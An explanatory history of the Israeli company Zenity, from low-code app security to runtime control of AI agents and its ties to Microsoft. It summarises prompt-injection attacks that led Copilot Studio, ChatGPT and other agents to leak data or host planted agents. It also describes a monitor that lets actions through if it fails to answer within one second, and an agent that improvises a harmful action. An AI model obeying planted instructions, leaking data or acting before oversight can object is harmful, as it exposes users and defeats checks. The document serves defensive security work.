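# Zenity: its founding by Ben Kliger and Michael Bargury, and its history as a company

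## Who founded Zenity, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Zenity is an Israeli cybersecurity company whose software finds the AI agents inside a large organisation, checks what they do and blocks actions that break the organisation's rules. Ben Kliger, its chief executive, and Michael Bargury, its chief technology officer, founded the company in 2021. On 3 December 2026, F5, an American seller of network and security software, announced that it would buy Zenity for about $700 million, a deal that still awaits regulators' approval (Otto, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, 2026).

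Zenity's first product protected applications that office staff build for themselves on low-code and no-code platforms, and had nothing to do with AI agents. These platforms let people build apps and automated tasks with visual tools, such as by dragging a form or a button into place, while writing little or no code. Microsoft's Power Platform is one, and VentureBeat's 2021 report on Zenity's debut also listed Salesforce, Mendix, Appian and Airtable as suppliers. The industry calls an employee outside the software teams who builds such things a "citizen developer". An example is an accountant who makes an app for approving invoices.

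Even when they talk about the company's beginnings, the founders now use two terms from later in its history, "copilot" and "AI agent". A copilot is an AI assistant inside workplace software that can read company data and answer or act for an employee. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions towards a goal, with little or no approval at each step.

### The founders

Kliger and Bargury both served in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and then worked at Microsoft on cloud security and on Azure, its cloud computing service, according to CTech's *Zenity comes out of stealth with $5 million Seed round* (2021).

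Kliger, then 38, described his earlier career in *Following in the footsteps of Wiz*, a May 2026 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. He recalled enlisting as a systems operator, moving to cybersecurity after about two years and signing on for one more year. He spent about a year at the Prime Minister's Office while finishing a degree in industrial engineering and management at Tel Aviv University. He then spent two years at the consulting firm Deloitte, where he worked on installing data security systems and on penetration testing, in which a hired team attacks an organisation's systems to find weak points. In 2014 he became a product manager at Fortscale, a start-up that looked for security threats in users' behaviour, and was among its first 20 employees.

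Kliger says he already wanted to start a business when he joined Microsoft, and took the job to learn how a large American corporation works. He began as a product manager in cloud security and rose to manage a group of product managers. His managers included Assaf Rappaport and Yinon Costica, who later founded the cloud security company Wiz. He credits them with teaching him how to build an organisation and how to set and reach a goal. He says in one profile that he stayed at Microsoft for five and a half years, and elsewhere gives the figure as "nearly 6".

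The public record on Bargury's earlier career is much thinner. According to *Michael Bargury*, a short biography from the security training organisation SANS, he headed security product efforts at Azure for connected devices, APIs (the interfaces through which one program calls another) and infrastructure as code (the practice of describing servers and networks in text files that a machine then uses to set them up). Infrastructure as code is fair preparation for low-code security, since in both fields a careless setting can expose as much data as a programming error.

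### How the founders explain the idea

In *Zenity*, a late 2023 interview with Pulse 2.0, Kliger and Bargury said the idea came from their time at Microsoft, where they had watched organisations struggle to govern citizen development, the building of apps and automations by business staff. They said that letting all staff do this exposed an organisation to security risks, compliance breaches and gaps in business continuity, since an app that people depend on may stop working, but that forbidding it held back the organisation's growth. They presented Zenity as the way to avoid having to choose between the two.

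A year later, in an interview for Pulse 2.0's *Zenity* (late 2024), Kliger described the problem as one within Microsoft itself. Speaking alone, after a new funding round, he said that he and Bargury had seen how often employees "across the company" made apps and automations "outside the purview of IT". Microsoft found these hard to secure, he said, and many had access to sensitive internal data and were poorly configured. The two accounts are compatible, since people who work on cloud security at Microsoft would presumably hear about customers' problems as well as their employer's. Neither account gives a date, a number or a particular incident, and no one outside Zenity and its investors has confirmed either.

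The August 2026 account of the founding is shorter and more general. In a press release on its latest funding, Zenity (2026) quoted Kliger as saying that he and Bargury founded the company "on the belief that software development has changed", that it no longer belongs only to highly skilled engineers, and that this calls for an entirely new approach to security. The release does not use the terms "low-code" or "citizen developer". Neither do the remarks Kliger made to Fortune at the same time, as Gordon reported them in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* (2026). He spoke of several waves of AI security in the past decade, starting with models and prompts, and called it "unique" to put the agent at the centre.

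The problem is the same in every account. People with no engineering training are making software that touches company data, and the security department cannot see or control it. The name for that software has changed over time. The 2021 reports describe a product for low-code and no-code applications and do not mention AI agents, so they do not support Kliger's statement in late 2024 that "since our founding" Zenity had built a security platform "solely focused on securing AI Agents". Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) more plausibly says that the founders started well before the generative AI boom of 2022 and that their product became relevant to agents over time.

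In the May 2026 profile, Kliger says he left Microsoft in 2021, which he calls a crazy year for the technology industry, and "started thinking" with Bargury about starting a company. Within a few months they had funding. They seem to have wanted to found a company first, rather than leaving Microsoft because they had found a problem. Low-code security seems to have been the subject that two people with their experience could get money for, though that doesn't mean the problem wasn't real.

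### Apps with little code to scan

Large companies already had tools for checking the software that their professional developers write. Static testing searches the source code for known kinds of error. Software composition analysis lists a program's outside components and compares them with lists of known flaws, and dynamic testing sends hostile input to the program while it runs. Development teams usually attach these checks to a release pipeline, a fixed series of automated steps that every change goes through, so the security team can examine each change before it reaches users.

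A citizen developer makes an app by dragging components together, picking a data source, setting who may open the app and publishing it. The founders said in 2023 that citizen development by definition "minimizes and obfuscates code as much as possible", and a year later Kliger described a world with no code to scan and no release pipelines. Intel Capital's *Secure Low-Code/ No Code App Development*, a statement by the investment firm that led Zenity's 2023 funding round, makes the same case and adds that the platform's supplier is responsible for the underlying infrastructure, while the customer remains responsible for whatever its staff build on it and for the data those apps touch. At Zenity's debut, Kliger had complained that companies did not realise they shared this responsibility.

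All these statements come from people with something to sell, and the figures for the size of the problem deserve the same caution. Intel Capital said, without giving a source, that a company's low-code apps and automations are often three to ten times the size of its professionally written software. It also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that low-code tools would account for 75% of new application development by 2026, up from 40% in 2021. Kliger gave the most concrete figures in late 2024, when he said that one customer, an unnamed Fortune 100 technology company, had about a million apps, automations, bots, copilots and agents. He said the company found 90,000 vulnerabilities in them and dealt with 80,000 within three months. He attributed the vulnerabilities to misconfigurations, risky default settings that the makers had left unchanged, and outside guests with privileged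 access to internal resources.

None of those causes is a mistake in the code, so a code scanner would miss them even if it had plenty of code to read. This is a stronger argument for a new kind of tool than the shortage of code. A hypothetical example shows how a scanner could miss such a fault.

Suppose Dana works in the accounts department of a company with 3,000 employees. The company keeps expense claims in a database, with names, amounts, receipts and bank account numbers. Dana's login can read and change every claim, because her job requires it. Omer, in sales, has no access to the database. Dana is tired of receiving claims by email, so she builds an expenses app on a no-code platform. To connect the app to the database, she signs in with her own login, and the platform stores that connection. Then she shares the app with the whole company.

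Omer opens the app to check on a train ticket. The app sends a query to the database over Dana's connection. The database checks what Dana may read, which is everything, and returns the results. Dana has designed the screen to show each person only their own claims, so Omer sees his train ticket and nothing looks wrong. But only this screen filter now keeps him from seeing his colleagues' bank details. If Dana has set it up badly, or if the platform lets users call the app's stored connection another way, such as from an app of their own, Omer can read all the claims. He can also change them, because Dana's login can. He might approve his own dinner or replace a colleague's account number with his, and the database log would record the change as Dana's.

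Now that Dana has shared her app, 3,000 people can potentially read bank details that only the accounts department could read before, and so can any intruder who steals one of their passwords. The app will also stop working for everyone if Dana resigns and the IT department closes her account. To fix this, someone must first know that the app exists, and then change its connection so that each user signs in to the database under their own name and sees only what they have permission to see, or so that the app uses a separate account with very narrow rights.

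Bargury wrote about this pattern while the company was young. In *Watch Out for User Impersonation in Low-Code/No-Code Apps*, Bargury (2022) warned that a well-meaning employee could unwittingly share their identity with other users. A month earlier, he had written that the platforms were in effect offering "credential-sharing as a service". The phrase implies that the suppliers deserve some of the blame, because the platform made it easy to do what Dana did.

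### The first product

Zenity's answer was a service that connects directly to each low-code platform a customer uses. In 2024 Kliger called it "agentless", in the older sense that the customer installs no monitoring program on its machines. The service lists all the apps and automations that employees have made on those platforms, including those the IT department doesn't know about. In the invented case, the security team would learn of Dana's app from this list.

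According to SiliconANGLE's *Zenity raises $5M in seed funding* (2021), the tools then assessed what an app does, how its security is configured, who may use it and where it sends data. Dana's app stands out when these are considered together, because a connection under a personal login is harmless in an app with one user, and an app open to the whole company may be harmless if it shows the canteen menu. The software scanned every component continuously, since a citizen developer can change an app at any hour without telling anyone, and flagged whatever violated the customer's security policy. According to VentureBeat's report, it also looked for anomalous behaviour by apps, data leaving the company and high-risk users, which recalls Kliger's years at Fortscale.

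The last step was to act on the findings. The security team could correct a single app, or set a policy that the software enforced automatically across the whole organisation. Intel Capital described such policies as guardrails that take account of an app's risk, environment and use. This step held the product's commercial promise, because Zenity was selling to companies that wanted to keep the platforms, and a company that only wanted safety could ban them. In a 2021 email to VentureBeat, Zenity also claimed that its product was the only one of its kind to work across different suppliers' platforms.

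Zenity now applies these steps, which its founders devised for apps, to AI agents. Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, describes software that maps a company's AI agents, logs their configuration, tools and data, and flags excessive permissions. Her example is an agent that can modify a database it only needs to read, which would trigger much the same warning as Dana's app.

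Zenity's website timeline dates the launch of its platform to April 2021, but VentureBeat gives that month as the start of the company itself. If both are right, the product can hardly have been finished at launch. Zenity made its public debut on 23 November 2021, with a $5 million seed round and a staff of 15, and said it was already working with Fortune 500 companies. The product became generally available, meaning any customer could buy it, in January 2022.

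### A public list of risks

Zenity's product was awkward to sell because customers had budgets for testing professional developers' code but usually none for testing apps built by their accountants, and many did not know they had a problem. In *From Unit 8200 to Enterprise Security*, Brett presents Kliger as setting out to create a new security category around citizen development. When Pulse 2.0 asked the founders in 2023 how large their market was, they cited a Gartner forecast of $12.3 billion for low-code development as a whole. They called the share that would go to security "very significant" but gave no figure.

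Bargury helped define the category at OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of the ten most serious risks in various kinds of software. He led its low-code security project and wrote about it for the trade site Dark Reading. The project produced the OWASP Low-Code/No-Code Top 10, which Kliger says was released in January 2023. OWASP says the list is mainly meant to help and educate organizations that want to adopt low-code platforms and build on them. The first risk on the list is account impersonation, which is the mistake Dana made. OWASP's *LCNC-SEC-01* describes apps with a developer's account embedded in them, which every user then implicitly uses, so an attacker can hide behind someone else's identity. The second risk is authorization misuse.

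The list was useful to Zenity because it named faults that few security teams had names for, and it had the backing of OWASP, which those teams already trusted. A security chief could more easily ask for money to deal with an OWASP risk than with a start-up's warning. Kliger counted the release among the company's milestones and said that Zenity's software matched the vulnerabilities it found to OWASP's categories. Bargury thus led the public description of a problem while selling a remedy for it, and someone with no product might have ranked the ten risks differently. The leading risk, account impersonation, doesn't depend on Bargury's word, since anyone can follow the mechanism from the stored login to the open database. It also ranks second, after "blind trust", in a related list, the OWASP Citizen Development Top 10.

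## How did a low-code security company become an AI agent security company?

In November 2023 Microsoft announced Copilot Studio, which let employees build AI assistants much as they had been building apps. Zenity already inspected employee-built apps, and it extended its product to the new assistants that same month. By 2026 it had moved further from low-code and was also selling protection for the coding agents that professional programmers use.

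Descriptions of Zenity changed quickly. When the company debuted in November 2021, CTech described it as a "governance and cybersecurity platform for Low-Code/No-Code applications". In a funding announcement on 12 September 2023, Zenity (2023) called itself "the world's first platform for securing low-code/no-code development" and mentioned generative AI only briefly, as a complication on low-code/no-code platforms and as another tool that companies were adopting. By 30 July 2024, Zenity (2024) called itself "a leader in securing enterprise copilots and low-code development". On 29 October, Zenity (2024) called itself "the leader in securing agentic AI", using the industry's term for AI agents and the systems around them, but the standard company paragraph at the end of that release still described a platform for "enterprise Copilots and Low-Code development".

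After that, low-code faded from the company's announcements. In a December 2025 release, Zenity called its platform "purpose-built for AI agents", and it used the same phrase for its August 2026 funding round. The phrase fits the parts that Zenity added later, but not the original platform, which Zenity built for apps and sold for almost two years before it covered any AI assistant. In late 2026, the introduction to Zenity's history page still named "enterprise copilots and low-code development" as the best expression of its mission.

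### The bridge from apps to assistants

Zenity announced support for Copilot Studio on 22 November 2023. According to Zenity's (2023) press release, the product could now list the custom assistants a company's staff had built, find those that exposed corporate data, identify each one's components and correct risky ones automatically. It already did the same for apps.

Zenity's blog post on the launch shows why the extension was small. It describes an accountant who builds a bot to track expense reports and gives it a personal login to a database, which the bot then uses for everyone. Zenity said builders do this more often than they make each user sign in, partly because some connections default to it and partly because it is easier.

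This is the same mistake Dana made, but with a chat window instead of an app. The evidence is again a stored login, a data source and a list of people allowed to use the assistant. The assistant may do more damage, though, because it will try to answer whatever people ask, while Dana's app showed them only what she had put on the screen.

In the same post, Zenity said it had raised its 2023 funding "with one eye" on securing generative AI, which it called a natural extension of its work. The September announcement modestly supports this claim, as it mentions generative AI twice in passing. It seems more accurate to say that Zenity had noticed generative AI and that Microsoft then gave it an opportunity to move into securing it.

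Zenity's next product came on 2 May 2024 and covered the assistant in Microsoft's office software, then called Copilot for Microsoft 365. Zenity (2024) presented it as a tool for posture management, which means finding and correcting risky settings and permissions before anything goes wrong. It focused on plugins, which employees build to connect the assistant to other systems, so Zenity was still inspecting things that business staff had made.

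The larger change came on 19 September 2024 with the "AI Trust Layer". Zenity (2024) said this would detect and stop suspicious activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot while the assistant was running, including data leaks and "promptware", meaning malicious instructions in material the assistant reads. This was runtime protection, which means watching a system as it works and allowing, changing or blocking its actions. Checking an assistant's settings will not find promptware, because even a perfectly configured assistant can read a malicious document.

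Zenity (2024) wrote in its blog post announcing the Trust Layer that the use of enterprise copilots was "undeniably a story in low-code application development". That is true of plugins and custom assistants, but an employee who asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a contract has built nothing. By September 2024, Zenity was also protecting an assistant that Microsoft had built.

### The numbers behind the argument

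Zenity used its own research to argue that low-code and AI were one problem. *The State of Enterprise Copilots & Low-Code Development in 2024*, released on 10 September 2024, reported that the average large enterprise had nearly 80,000 apps and copilots that staff had built outside the normal software process, and that 62% of them contained security vulnerabilities.

The data came from "many of the world's largest organizations" in technology, healthcare, manufacturing, energy and financial services, according to the press release published by CIO Influence. According to Zenity's web page for the report, the company collected the data over the previous year, and the organisations used seven such platforms on average. Neither page gives the number of organisations or explains how Zenity chose them. If they were mostly Zenity's customers, they may have had more of this software than other large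 companies, or more reason to worry about it.

It is also unclear whether 62% is the share of items with faults. The release lists roughly 50,000 vulnerabilities among the 80,000 items, and 50,000 divided by 80,000 is 62.5%. That equals the share of faulty items only if no item has more than one fault. If every faulty item had two, 25,000 items would be faulty, or 31%. Zenity wrote in a notice for a webinar on the report that over 62% contain "at least one security violation", so the company may have counted items correctly and the match may be a coincidence, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

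Few of the 80,000 items were AI assistants. According to the release, the average organisation had built a little over 2,600 active copilots, about 3% of the total if the 80,000 includes them. Zenity called the whole group "apps and copilots" in September and "AI agents, apps, and automations" in its October funding announcement. Zenity's *Secure AI Agents Everywhere*, a later web page, gives the number as "over 80,000" beside a statement that agents are "foundationally built and extended" with low-code platforms. A reader could easily conclude that large companies had tens of thousands of AI agents in 2024, which the research did not show.

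Zenity's other figures came from Kliger, who said that one customer had 90,000 vulnerabilities in about a million items and that most were dealt with in three months. That is nine vulnerabilities per hundred items, compared with 62 per hundred in the average enterprise. Both figures may be true, since a customer can choose to count only serious faults, but the sevenfold gap suggests that the result depends heavily on what is counted.

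Two other accounts may be versions of the same story, though Zenity has not said whether they describe one customer. In June, Bargury (2024) wrote in *What Application Security Within Shadow IT Looks Like* about a team of two who had found 80,000 vulnerabilities and fixed 70,000 within 90 days. His account is about citizen developers and their apps, and does not mention copilots or agents. A current product page, Zenity's *The Runtime Boundary for Autonomous AI*, credits a "Fortune 20" technology company with fixing 90% of its existing vulnerabilities in four months with two staff. All these numbers come from the company. They are reasonable evidence that Zenity's software can find and fix faulty settings in bulk, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can control an AI agent.

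### Other suppliers' agents

During 2025 Zenity extended its product well beyond Microsoft's assistants and the people who build them. In a review of that year, Zenity listed three groups of agents it now covered. Some came ready-made inside business software, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Salesforce's Agentforce. Companies built others themselves on cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The last group ran on employees' computers and included coding assistants and agentic browsers, in which an AI system can read pages and act for the user. In the December 2025 release, Zenity named ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Dia as the first browsers it would support.

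Zenity had always stressed that its product was "agentless", meaning that it worked without a monitoring program of the kind called an agent. AI agents that run on laptops forced the company to give up part of this original sales pitch, because it needed such a program, which the December release calls a "device agent", to watch a browser.

Zenity also began to inspect connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. This was closer to its old work, because a tool connection, like the one in Dana's app, has settings and permissions, and someone has to know it exists before checking them.

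By the end of 2025 the product could report on agents across all three groups, but the review lists "Inline Prevention", the feature that blocks an action as an agent attempts it, only for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and employees' devices. To block an action, Zenity's software has to get between the agent and the tool it is about to use. When another company runs the agent, that company generally has to provide a way to do this. According to a later notice on Zenity's blog, an update from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, made Zenity's runtime control of Claude Enterprise possible by letting security teams check Claude's tool calls before they run.

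### How the present product is said to work

In August 2026 Zenity reorganised the platform into three parts, Surface, Enforce and Protect, according to its blog post on the release. Surface finds and inventories agents, maps the data and systems each one can reach, checks settings and permissions, and tests which routes an attacker could actually use. Enforce checks each action as it happens and allows or blocks it. Protect watches for threats that get through and keeps a record for investigators, whose findings lead to new rules.

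The inventory and the settings checks come from the low-code product, while enforcement is newer and harder. SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding* (2026) explains that the software determines an agent's intended business purpose, then monitors whether its actions fit the organisation's policies. Zenity said in its funding announcement the same day that the platform "deterministically allows, modifies or blocks an action before it occurs" by understanding the agent's intent.

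"Deterministically" means that the same inputs always give the same result. That sentence combines two steps, estimating what the agent is up to and applying a rule to the estimate, and only the rule can be relied on to be deterministic.

Suppose Dana's company replaces her app with an agent that answers questions about expenses and pays approved claims. The agent reads the bank details of 40 employees and prepares to send them to an address outside the company. A fixed rule might forbid any agent that has read bank details from sending a file outside the company in the same session. The software checks two recorded facts against the rule and blocks the transfer, as it would every time. It will also block the monthly payment file to the company's own bank unless someone writes an exception.

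Estimating the agent's purpose could avoid that nuisance. The agent's job is to pay staff, so sending a file to the bank fits that purpose, while sending one to a stranger does not. But the software must infer whether an action fits from the agent's instructions, permissions and earlier steps, and it can be wrong. If it mistakes a thief's address for the bank's, a rule that allows legitimate payments will also allow the file to go to the thief.

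According to Wise's guide on Zenity's website, *Why Every AI Agent Needs a Runtime Boundary*, the software can log an action quietly, block it, or cut the agent off. Its response depends partly on who owns the agent and what has already happened in the session. About a third of Zenity's ready-made rules look for a sequence of steps, like the one in the example. Neither the guide nor the product page explains how the software would "modify" an action, which the funding announcement lists as an option.

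The customer examples in the guide hardly need an estimate of intent. One financial firm blocks any message to an agent that names a certain confidential project, and requires every agent to have a registered human owner whose account is still active. An asset manager stops its agents from contacting particular outside websites. Software can check these conditions directly, and such rules may well be the most dependable part of the product. Wise also recommends running each new rule for a while without letting it block anything, and sending severe or ambiguous cases to a person. Both are sensible precautions because the system will sometimes be wrong.

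There seems to be no public, independent test of how often Zenity's software judges an agent correctly, and the company's announcements give no error rates. *Governing a massively growing agent attack surface* (2026), a short brief by the analyst firm Intellyx, confirms that Zenity presents the product as running in line with an agent's work, but does not test the product.

### Zenity Labs

Zenity's research team, now called Zenity Labs, looks for security flaws in other companies' products and publishes them. Its targets have changed along with the company's market, and in 2022 and 2023 they included three low-code or automation products. In summer 2022 Bargury presented research on Microsoft's Power Automate, and that September Zenity (2022) disclosed a severe flaw in Zapier, a service for automating office tasks. In August 2023 Bargury showed at the Black Hat security conference how guest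 accounts could reach company data through Microsoft's Power Apps, as The Register's *Microsoft 365 guest accounts + Power Apps = security nightmare* (2023) reported.

In 2024 the team turned to AI systems, and that August it presented attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A year later it published a group of flaws under the name AgentFlayer, which affected ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein and Google Gemini, according to TRT World's *Israeli cybersecurity firm reveals 'zero-click' hack targeting ChatGPT*. The Jerusalem Post also lists the programming tool Cursor. In March 2026 the team reported flaws in Perplexity's Comet and other agentic browsers, and it published a fuller account in August. In July it disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents that could have let an outsider plant an agent inside a company. In August it also reported dozens of malicious "skills",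 or add-ons for AI agents, that had escaped detection.

The research helped to change the business but did not start the change. Zenity supported Copilot Studio in response to Microsoft's launch, nine months before the team's first big presentation on copilots. The research is more clearly linked to the AI Trust Layer, which Zenity announced a few weeks after the 2024 presentation and explicitly tied to it. A company can hardly build such a product in a few weeks, so Zenity was probably working on the research and the software at the same time. In late 2025 Zenity also said it had based its protection for OpenAI's AgentKit, a set of tools for building agents, on Labs research. For agentic browsers, though, the product came about three months before the disclosure.

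Zenity can be criticised for publicising a danger and then selling the remedy, which it does openly. In one post about the Workspace Agents flaw, it explains how its software would detect the planted agent. It also paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey in which nearly half of organisations reported a security incident involving an AI agent.

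Other people can check the flaws Zenity finds. Zenity reports them to the suppliers, who know their own products and have no wish to publicize invented flaws. The Zapier case is the best documented. Zenity's *ZAPESCAPE* says the company coordinated its account with Zapier, which had fully dealt with the problem, and MITRE's *CVE-2022-28802* (2022) is a public record of the flaw. OpenAI removed the cause of the Workspace Agents flaw, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*. However, TRT World reported in 2025 that some suppliers had dismissed the findings as "intended behaviour".

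The fact that a supplier fixed a flaw is good evidence that the flaw was real. It is weaker evidence that the flaw was dangerous in practice, since TechRadar also reported that nobody had detected any abuse of the Workspace Agents flaw before the fix, and it is no evidence that Zenity's product would have stopped an attack. The survey is less trustworthy than the reports of flaws, because readers cannot repeat it and its sponsor had an interest in the result.

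### How much carried over

In a late 2024 interview with Pulse 2.0, Kliger argued that copilots and low-code had "the same theme", because both bring people with no development skills closer to technology. He called protecting agents a "natural evolution" of the company's work.

He has a good case for the first year of the change. The buyers were the same large companies, and Zenity already had connections to Microsoft's Power Platform, Salesforce and Zapier, among others. The same accountants and sales managers were making the assistants, and they made the same mistakes with logins and sharing. Some of the old customers evidently stayed. On its page about controlling agents, Zenity quotes a large pharmaceutical company where 82% of builders are not professional developers, a statistic it could also have used to sell low-code security.

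The argument is weaker for Zenity's later work. The company had to add software that follows an agent through a long task and can interrupt it, and a program that runs on employees' machines. It now also worries about agents that nobody has attacked or misconfigured. Its August 2026 post described an agent that meets an obstacle, improvises, and takes a harmful action because it looked reasonable at the time. Dana's app could not improvise like this, although it could expose every bank account in the company.

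Coding agents fit Zenity's original idea least. The company began by securing software that had no code to scan and no release pipeline, whereas a programmer using a coding agent has both, and usually a security team that already knows how to use them.

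## What part has Microsoft played in Zenity's history?

Microsoft employed both of Zenity's founders and makes the main products that Zenity secures. Its venture fund invested in Zenity in 2024. Microsoft then helped Zenity find customers, while Zenity's researchers kept publishing flaws in Microsoft's software. By late 2026 Microsoft was also selling its own controls for AI agents, some of which do the same job as Zenity's.

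Zenity's business was tied to Microsoft's products well before Microsoft invested in the company. Bargury had been publicly criticising those products since 2022, and Microsoft almost certainly knew this when it invested.

### An investment from Microsoft's venture fund

On 30 July 2024, Zenity announced a "strategic investment" led by M12, Microsoft's venture fund. The announcement doesn't include the amount or any other investor's name. Kliger said the deal would let Zenity draw on Microsoft's resources and plan with Microsoft how to sell to the customers they share.

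Jason McBride, an investment partner at M12, said the fund had seen Zenity's effect "within Microsoft firsthand", and that this had confirmed its decision to deepen the partnership. Microsoft was evidently already using Zenity's product, or had at least tried it, but McBride did not say whether it was a paying customer. M12 probably also had a commercial motive, because Microsoft will earn less from Copilot Studio if large companies limit its use for fear of what their accountants might build with it.

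The original announcement of M12's investment is dated July 2024, and Zenity's company timeline gives the same month. A later notice, My Startup World's *Zenity joins Microsoft for Startups Pegasus Program*, mistakenly puts the investment in 2023. Zenity did raise money that year, but Intel Capital led the round.

Zenity did not name M12 among the investors when it announced its August 2026 funding round. That alone doesn't show whether M12 has kept its shares or whether the two companies are on good terms.

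### Flaws in Copilot, a week later

On 7 August 2024, eight days after the M12 announcement, Bargury criticised Copilot Studio, one of Microsoft's newest products, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. According to Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy*, he said that assistants made with it were not secure by default. Microsoft claimed at the time that 50,000 organisations were using Copilot Studio. OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, dates his disclosure of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot to 8 August.

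The timing was probably less awkward than it looks. According to Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference*, Bargury had first reported the flaws to Microsoft privately, and he praised the company's work on securing Copilot. Microsoft's security staff therefore knew before the demonstration, and M12 could have asked them about the flaws.

Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, said he appreciated Bargury's work and that Microsoft was working with him on the problems, Fortune (2024) reported, citing Wired. In a statement that Thurrott quoted, Misner compared the risks to those of other "post-compromise" techniques, which intruders use after breaking in, and said that prevention and monitoring help to stop them. He named no fix in either remark, and relying on monitoring puts part of the burden on customers, who have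 to do much of it themselves.

Zenity launched its AI Trust Layer that September. Help Net Security's launch notice, *Zenity unveils agent-less security solution for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, mentioned M12's investment in one paragraph and the Black Hat research in the next. Zenity was using both Microsoft's backing and the flaws in Microsoft's product to sell the Trust Layer. Microsoft had no obvious reason to object, because a company that bought it would presumably keep paying for Copilot.

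### Selling through Microsoft

Zenity next joined the Pegasus Program, an invitation-only scheme within Microsoft for Startups that helps young companies find business customers. The acceptance notice is undated, but it mentions that Zenity's researchers had spoken "in October" at BlueHat, Microsoft's security conference, which suggests a date of late 2024 or early 2025.

Zenity stood to gain introductions and help with sales. According to the notice, it would help customers adopt Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Studio and Power Platform, so Microsoft stood to gain wider use of these products. Kevin Magee, who directed cybersecurity at Microsoft for Startups, told My Startup World that leading enterprises needed security and governance before they could adopt agents and citizen-built apps, and that Zenity was contributing to this.

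On 11 March 2025 Zenity announced that customers could buy its product in the Azure Marketplace, where Microsoft sells other companies' cloud software alongside its own. On 30 September Zenity (2025) said that it had joined the partner group for the new Microsoft Security Store, and that Microsoft had chosen it partly because of the two companies' close relationship. Dorothy Li, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the store, said it offered simpler billing and verified integrations. Selling through Microsoft is useful for a small supplier because a large company may take months to approve a new vendor but already has an account with Microsoft. The announcements do not give the value of Zenity's sales through Microsoft.

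### A critical flaw in Copilot Studio

While Zenity was preparing to sell through the Azure Marketplace, Microsoft was investigating another report from Zenity. Zenity's researchers had copied a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, and found that an outsider could make the copy disclose customer records. Microsoft had shown McKinsey's agent on its official YouTube channel as an example of what Copilot Studio could do.

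According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March, two days after the marketplace announcement. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, and Zenity tested it successfully the next day. On 28 April Microsoft paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty and rated the flaw as critical information disclosure.

This chronology comes from Zenity, but *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Microsoft confirmed the part that matters most to customers, that the attack no longer works. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) is by an independent specialist who admits to being instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports but took this one seriously because Microsoft had.

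Microsoft did not explain its fix to Zenity, whose tests indicated that the fix was mainly a filter for prompt injection, the use of planted instructions like those in promptware. Zenity Labs argued that no filter can catch every wording of such instructions. Bargury told Mitchell that the wider problem was inherent to AI agents, so companies would have to manage it. Zenity sells tools for managing it, but Office 365 for IT Pros, which sold no such tools, also expected attackers to find new wordings.

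### One second to object

On 4 September 2025 Zenity (2025) announced a public preview of an integration that lets its software check what a Copilot Studio agent is about to do and, if necessary, stop it. Shay Gurman, Microsoft's vice president for Copilot Studio, said the integration made it easier for companies to expand their use of agents. Microsoft could offer cautious customers an outside check, and Zenity could prevent damage instead of reporting it afterwards.

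Microsoft explained the mechanism in a blog post. When someone sends an agent a request, the agent first makes a plan, including which tools to use. Before the agent acts, Copilot Studio sends the plan to the outside security system, along with the request, the chat history and the exact values the agent will give each tool. If the system approves the plan or doesn't reply within one second, the agent continues. If the system objects in that time, the agent stops and tells the user.

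Suppose Dana's company built its expenses agent in Copilot Studio, and the agent plans to email 40 employees' bank details to a stranger. Copilot Studio sends the plan to Zenity. If Zenity replies "block" after 0.4 seconds, the email isn't sent, but if its servers are busy and the reply takes 1.3 seconds, the agent has already gone ahead.

Microsoft's choice is reasonable, because few customers would tolerate agents that froze whenever an outside supplier's service was slow or down. But it fits poorly with Zenity (2025), which announced the integration's general release on 18 November and promised "hard boundaries" and "deterministic" control. Under the rules Microsoft published for the preview, a boundary was enforced only if the answer arrived within a second.

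The integration also gave Zenity no exclusive access. Microsoft called the feature "bring your own protection" and listed its own product, Defender, first, as available that day, followed by unnamed outside security companies and tools that customers build themselves. In its setup manual, Zenity directs customers to Microsoft's general guide for connecting such products. Two much larger security companies use the same connection, according to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* and Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security*. Suppliers can still differ in how they use the data. CrowdStrike examines only the tool's name and inputs, not the conversation, whereas Zenity says it also considers the agent's behaviour and intent.

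Zenity's November announcement also covered Microsoft Foundry, where professional developers build agents. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, said the integration gave companies "real-time control and visibility" over agents built with either product. The Foundry version became generally available in March 2026, when Zenity still listed protection against tool misuse as "coming soon".

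In July 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros wrote that outside companies could work only with the interfaces and data Microsoft gave them, and that dealing with prompt injection would remain Microsoft's job. Within two months Microsoft had opened the connection, which made the second claim look too strong. The first still holds and describes Zenity's position well, because Microsoft decides what Zenity's software can see in Copilot Studio, how long it has to answer, and what happens if it answers late.

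### Microsoft's own agent security

Microsoft put Agent 365 on general sale on 1 May 2026. Microsoft (2026) described it as a "control plane", a single place from which a company can list its agents, see what they are doing and restrict them. It costs $15 per user per month and is also included in the Microsoft 365 E7 subscription. If all 3,000 employees at Dana's company used agents, separate licences would cost $540,000 a year.

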